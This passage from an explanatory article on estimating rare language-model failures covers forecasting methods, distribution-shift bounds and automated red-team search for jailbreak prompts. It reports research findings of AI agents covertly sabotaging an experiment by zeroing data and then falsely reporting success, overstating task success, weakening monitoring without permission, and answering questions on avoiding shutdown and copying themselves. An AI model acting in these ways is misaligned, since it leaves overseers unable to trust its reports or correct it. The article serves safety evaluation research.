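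The method also did well on a different kind of behaviour. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 sets of developer instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The method's average error in estimating the highest probability of a misaligned answer was 0.06 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal baseline. The questions were artificial, and the researchers caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour in open-ended situations.

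Angell and colleagues tested a simpler forecast on their 7,725 rewrites. They randomly assigned 30% to an evaluation set and the rest to a simulated deployment. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation prompts with a q of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

For example, if 1% of the evaluation prompts exceed τ, the chance that at least one of 100 new prompts exceeds it is about 63%. The predictions closely matched the simulated deployment at several values of τ.

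This test was easier than Jones and colleagues' because the simulated deployment was only 2.3 times the size of the evaluation set, and a random split usually puts different rewrites of the same request on both sides. The formula also gives a forecast of zero for any number of new prompts if no evaluation prompt exceeds τ, because F(τ) is then 1. Angell and colleagues suggest combining their estimates of q with Jones and colleagues' extrapolation, which would replace the fixed target sentence with a judge's verdict on whole responses.

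### The same distribution before and after release

Both forecasts depend on the evaluation prompts and the deployment prompts coming from the same distribution. In Jones and colleagues' experiments this holds by design, because the same model wrote all the queries on a given substance from the same instruction, and the researchers divided them at random. The experiments therefore test whether 1,000 queries from a generator can predict another 90,000 from that generator, but not what happens when the two distributions differ.

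Pernice and Aranguri argue that the straight line may reflect how harmfulness varies between the prompts in a dataset more than how the model behaves in any given situation. If so, a different set of prompts could give a different line for the same model.

Another experiment by Jones and colleagues shows that the choice of generator can matter. They asked whether an evaluator with a fixed budget should use Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku to write queries that elicit harmful answers. In some comparisons, the highest q from one model's queries was more than 100 times the highest from the other's. Part of that gap could come from the number of queries, since the budget paid for 10 to 100 times as many from Haiku. Using their forecasts, they picked the better generator 63% of the time overall and 79% of the time when the gap was more than 100-fold.

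A sample can also miss a whole type of prompt. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 involves a new tool, and the model fails on half of those prompts. An evaluation set of 1,000 prompts has only about a 1% chance of including one, so the ten highest scores used to fit the line would almost always come from other kinds of prompt. A set of 100,000 deployment prompts from the same distribution has about a 63% chance of including at least one.

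Extrapolating further makes this more likely. Jones and colleagues forecast across at most about three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test prompts to ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages would span more than six. They expect the method to extend to larger deployments, but checking that directly would mean measuring q for millions or billions of prompts.

Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the evaluation set from past queries or a small trial release, but they acknowledge that attackers and new uses can change the mix of prompts. Their method could also run during deployment, with the evaluator tracking the highest q so far and updating the forecast as new prompts arrive. The sample would then follow changes in use, but the first users would already have been exposed to the model.

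## What does a result under one distribution say about another?

A reference distribution usually differs from real traffic, so an estimate made under one applies to the other only to the extent that the two are similar.

### Two bounds

Write P for the reference distribution, Q for the deployment distribution and F for the set of prompts on which the model fails. P(F) is the tail probability that the evaluator measured, and Q(F) is the one that users will experience. The reweighting identity behind importance sampling, which Wu and Hilton use to estimate P(F), also connects it to Q(F):

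Q(F) = Σ P(x) · [Q(x)/P(x)], summed over all prompts x in F.

If no prompt is more than M times as probable under Q as under P, every ratio in the sum is at most M, so

Q(F) ≤ M · P(F).

With M = 100, a measured probability of one in a million guarantees a deployment rate of at most one in 10,000.

M depends on the single most extreme prompt. The chi-squared divergence averages over all prompts instead:

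χ² = Σ P(x) · [Q(x)/P(x) − 1]².

It is zero when the distributions are identical. Multiplying out the square shows that the average squared ratio under P is 1 + χ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. Applying this to the ratio and to an indicator that is 1 on failing prompts and 0 elsewhere gives

Q(F) ≤ √((1 + χ²) · P(F)).

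If P(F) is 10^-6 and the divergence is 99, the right-hand side is √(100 × 10^-6), or 0.01. A model that fails on one reference prompt in a million could therefore fail on up to 1% of real prompts. Both bounds also hold when the model samples its responses, if the probability of failure on each prompt replaces the indicator.

The 1% is close to what can really happen. If Q made every failing prompt 9,950 times as common and everything else about 1% rarer, the divergence would be just under 99 and the failure rate 0.995%. A slightly sharper version of the bound gives exactly these extreme cases:

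Q(F) ≤ P(F) + √(χ² · P(F) · (1 − P(F))).

| Chi-squared divergence | Highest possible Q(F) when P(F) is one in a million | Increase over P(F) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01% | about 100-fold |
| 1 | 0.1% | about 1,000-fold |
| 99 | 1% | about 10,000-fold |
| 7,500 | 8.7% | about 87,000-fold |

At a divergence of 0.01, someone shown a single prompt, equally likely to come from either distribution, could guess its source correctly at most 52.5% of the time. Yet the failure rate could be 100 times higher under Q. A judge model's failure to tell simulated from real, as in OpenAI's test of its tool simulator, is therefore weak evidence about rare failures.

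The last row matches the earlier example of 40-token prompts whose probability ratio was 1.5 or 0.5 at each position. In that example, M is 1.5^40, or about 11 million, so the bound based on M is above 1 and doesn't constrain the failure rate.

Because of the square root, guarantees also require a very large number of reference prompts. With a divergence of 99, guaranteeing a deployment failure rate of at most one in a million would require P(F) to be at most about 10^-14. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take about 300 trillion reference prompts without a failure.

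### Missing ratios and missing prompts

Calculating M or the divergence requires the probability of every prompt under Q, which a company cannot get by counting prompts in its records. The company could train a classifier to tell reference prompts from real ones and convert its output into estimated probability ratios. But a few rare prompts with very large ratios can account for most of the divergence, and the sample may contain none of them.

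Measured failure rates set a minimum for M, because M cannot be smaller than Q(F)/P(F). Eshra and colleagues found a 59-fold change in Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2's failure rate between surrogates, so M is about 59 or more for those two distributions. The sharper bound puts the divergence at about 31 or more, but neither calculation gives a maximum.

Q also depends on whose use is sampled. In Zhang's coding sessions, the rate at which agents severely overstated their success was 1.8% in the public dataset and 0.1% at Transluce. The rates of weakening monitoring or review without permission were 1.9% and 0.0%. Some of the gap may come from differences between the agents, but a developer with only the Transluce sessions would have estimated much lower rates for real use than one with only the public dataset.

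Both bounds fail completely wherever P gives a prompt no probability, because the ratio there is infinite. If s is the share of real traffic that P can never produce, the most an evaluator can say is

Q(F) ≤ M · P(F) + s,

where M covers the remaining traffic. The share s is close to 1 both for RARETRAP's strings of unrelated tokens and for a file of recorded conversations.

Replaying old conversations is still useful because new prompts resemble old ones, and evaluators assume that the model fails on similar prompts at similar rates. They can make that assumption explicit by sorting prompts into types and assuming that each type has the same failure rate under P and Q. M then only has to bound how much each type's share of traffic grows, which a company can work out by counting prompts. In the earlier spreadsheet example, one type of request grew from 0.01% to 10% of traffic, so M is 1,000.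 Multiplying the old failure rate of 0.000002 by M gives a bound of 0.002, and the true new rate was 0.001. But sorting the same traffic by language might have shown no change, and an evaluator who relied on that would have put M near 1 and got a bound hundreds of times below the true rate.

### When an adversary chooses the distribution

An attacker who knows one failing prompt can send nothing else. Under greedy decoding Q(F) is then 1, however small P(F) was.

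The same thing happens if the attacker spreads the attack over all the failing prompts in proportion to their probability under P. This distribution is G*, the ideal proposal from importance sampling, so the best distribution for an evaluator to sample from is also the worst one to deploy under. M and 1 + χ² both equal 1/P(F), and both bounds equal 1. An average failure rate under P cannot rule out such an attack unless it is exactly zero, and even then it rules out only attacks that use prompts P can produce.

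A few attackers can change the overall rate. If one message in 10,000 comes from someone with a working prompt and the rest follow P, a failure rate of one in a million becomes about one in 10,000. P(F) does determine how many attempts an attacker would need if they could only draw prompts at random from P, which here is a million on average. Real attackers search more cleverly, so an evaluator needs to know whether anyone can find a failing prompt, and with how much effort.

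### Automated search

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained one language model, the investigator, to write prompts that make another model behave in a specified way. They first trained it to predict which prompt had led to a given response, then to prefer prompts that made the desired response more probable. After these two stages, the investigator often relied on a single strategy, such as asking the target model to repeat the desired response. They then added rounds of training that penalised prompts earlier versions would have written, and this led the investigator to new strategies.

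For each of 50 harmful goals, the investigator wrote 25 prompts and the researchers kept the most promising one. These prompts were developed against Llama-3.1-8B and worked on it for all 50 goals. They also worked for 98% of the goals on Llama-3.3-70B and 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These percentages are shares of goals, so the 100% on Llama-3.1-8B would be the same whether working prompts made up half of all prompts or a tiny fraction.

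Li and colleagues' training objective comes close to one that would yield a probability. At one setting, an ideal investigator would sample prompts from the target model's own distribution over text, conditional on the prompts producing the desired response. This is G* again, so an evaluator could reweight the prompts and recover a tail probability under the target's text distribution. But Li and colleagues wanted varied and effective prompts, and in one experiment they gave naturalness a tenth of the weight that this setting requires.

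Search is harder when failures are so rare that the investigator never finds one to learn from. Transluce addresses this with the propensity bound, a way to "lower bound how often and how much" responses meet stated criteria, according to the summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*. Transluce used it to find realistic prompts that led open models to encourage self-harm. According to *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on this work, the responses come from a separate proposal model, which gives the investigator a smoother signal.

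*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) gives the formula. The proposal model, which shows the behaviour more readily than the target, writes a response y to prompt x. The prompt then receives the score

λ · S(x, y) + ln T(y | x) − ln G(y | x).

S measures how well the response meets the criteria, and λ sets how much S counts. T is the probability that the target would write that response, and G is the probability that the proposal model would. A prompt scores well if the target could plausibly have written the bad response itself, even if it has not yet.

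If every response from the proposal model shows the behaviour, the target's probability of showing it on the prompt is at least the average of T/G over those responses, where T and G are the probabilities of a response under the target and the proposal. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so the logarithm of the target's probability is at least the average of ln T − ln G. If that average is −9.2, the target shows the behaviour in at least about 1 in 10,000 responses to the prompt. This bound applies only to one prompt that the search selected, and it doesn't measure how often people send that prompt. Computing the bound also requires the target's token probabilities.

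The rates in *WeirdChat*, Transluce's public catalogue of odd behaviour (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), have the same limitation. The researchers used automated search to collect over 1,300 patterns from six open models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash replying in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. They sampled many new responses to the prompts they had found, and the behaviours appeared in anything from 1% of responses to nearly all. Search can also exploit mistakes in grading. An early version of their judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouraging self-harm, so people had to review transcripts and correct the grading rules.

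In Anthropic's *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), one model reads a description of a behaviour, invents scenarios meant to bring it out, and plays the user and any software tools. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and *Bloom* reports the share scoring at least 7 as the elicitation rate. This rate is a tail probability estimated by direct sampling, but under a distribution of scenarios designed to cause the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues say that the true prevalence is generally unknown.

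Bloom's distribution depends on the model that runs the conversations. In one test, a model instructed to become more and more cheerful as a conversation went on scored about one point higher than an unaltered model when GPT-5 ran the conversations, and about six points higher when the other models ran them. Conversations also adapt to the target's replies and can end as soon as the behaviour appears, so two targets receive different prompts even from the same configuration. The main experiments used 300 conversations per model and behaviour, so even if the behaviour never appeared, that would only put its rate below about 1% under Bloom's own distribution.

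### Acting on an example

Jones and colleagues object that optimisation can find failures too rare to come up in practice, and can miss others because it searches the wrong kind of input or stops short of the worst case. It can therefore find real failures without finding the ones that matter to users.

In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) address the first half of this objection by searching for categories of ordinary queries instead of exact prompts. They used public chats, including WildChat, to train the models that generate the categories and queries. They found, for example, that queries about technological timelines were far more likely to produce claims of AI supremacy if they were in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. Across seven models, both of their search algorithms found categories that produced worse behaviour than those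 found by random sampling with the same number of queries.

Their score for a category is an average severity, not a probability, but a company can count how much of its traffic falls into a category. If category C makes up a share Q(C) of traffic and the model fails on a share r of it, then

Q(F) ≥ Q(C) · r.

If one message in 50,000 falls in a category where the model fails 5% of the time, the overall failure rate is at least one in a million. Searching for such categories can therefore establish a lower bound on the overall rate, but it cannot establish an upper bound.

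A developer may not need even this much. *BLOOM-WILT*, which adds stronger search to Bloom, argues that an example is more useful than a probability because developers can diagnose its cause and use it to train the model or a monitor. A case in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) supports this. In a simulated AI laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment, secretly replaced the data it depended on with zeros, and reported that the run had completed without errors. It covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs.

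With so few runs, the true rate for that scenario could be anywhere from about 34% to 74%, and nobody knows how often real laboratories create similar conditions. But checking the data before each run takes little effort, and undetected sabotage could do serious damage, so the check makes sense for a wide range of probabilities. Knowing the probability matters more when the remedy is burdensome, such as delaying a release, or when a developer has 1,300 odd behaviours and time to fix only a few.

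It is much harder to draw conclusions from a search that finds nothing. Ten other models showed no covert sabotage in 200 runs, but the researchers had refined the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Lynch and colleagues warn that a low rate may only mean they did not find the version of the scenario that would affect a given model. *BLOOM-WILT* used a stronger search and overturned Bloom's safety rankings of the models it tested.

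### Uses of a chosen distribution

An evaluator can use failure rates measured under one distribution P to rank two models under another distribution Q, even if Q is unknown, when one model's failures are a subset of the other's. If, under greedy decoding, model B fails on every prompt where model A fails, then A's failure rate is no higher than B's under any distribution. The evaluator can look for exceptions by sending both models the same prompts. If only A fails on some of them, a different mix of prompts could reverse the ranking.

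Gupta and colleagues tested how stable such rankings are by ranking four Claude models on how much they favour themselves when asked to judge impartially. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement between rankings) to 1 (complete agreement), was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts and 0.63 when they varied conversation length. It was 0.38 when they varied the evaluator's reasoning effort, a level of agreement that could be due to chance (p = 0.21). Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased in nearly every configuration, but the order of the other three changed considerably.

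Measuring under the same P before and after a fix can also show whether the fix worked on the prompts P covers. Repeating the comparison under a second distribution that wasn't used to develop the fix gives some evidence about whether the improvement carries over to other prompts.

Evaluators can also report results under several distributions. If real traffic were a mixture of them, its failure rate would lie between the lowest and highest results, whatever the proportions. Any mixture of the two surrogates' prompts, for example, would give Qwen3.8-27B a repetition rate between its two estimates, 0.00088 and 0.050. No value of M is necessary. But if a share ε of traffic lies outside every distribution tested, the model could fail on all of it, and the upper limit becomes

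(1 − ε) · highest result + ε.

If the highest estimate under any tested distribution is one in a million, and those distributions leave 1% of traffic uncovered, the upper limit on the behaviour's probability across all traffic is just over 1%. Adding distributions lowers this limit only if they cover prompts that the others missed.

Even if the choice of P is arbitrary, the resulting figures can still be useful for comparing models. Car makers measure fuel consumption on a fixed driving cycle that no driver follows exactly, and buyers can still use the results to compare cars. The greater danger is that a developer will measure its model under ten distributions and publish the lowest figure. Publishing the distribution before testing would prevent this, and an outside body could choose it. Gupta and colleagues already tell Bloom's users to cite every result with the configuration that produced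 it.

The objection is stronger against absolute limits. If the limit were repetition on at most 1% of prompts, Qwen3.8-27B would pass under one surrogate and fail under the other, so whoever sets the limit also has to choose and justify the distribution.
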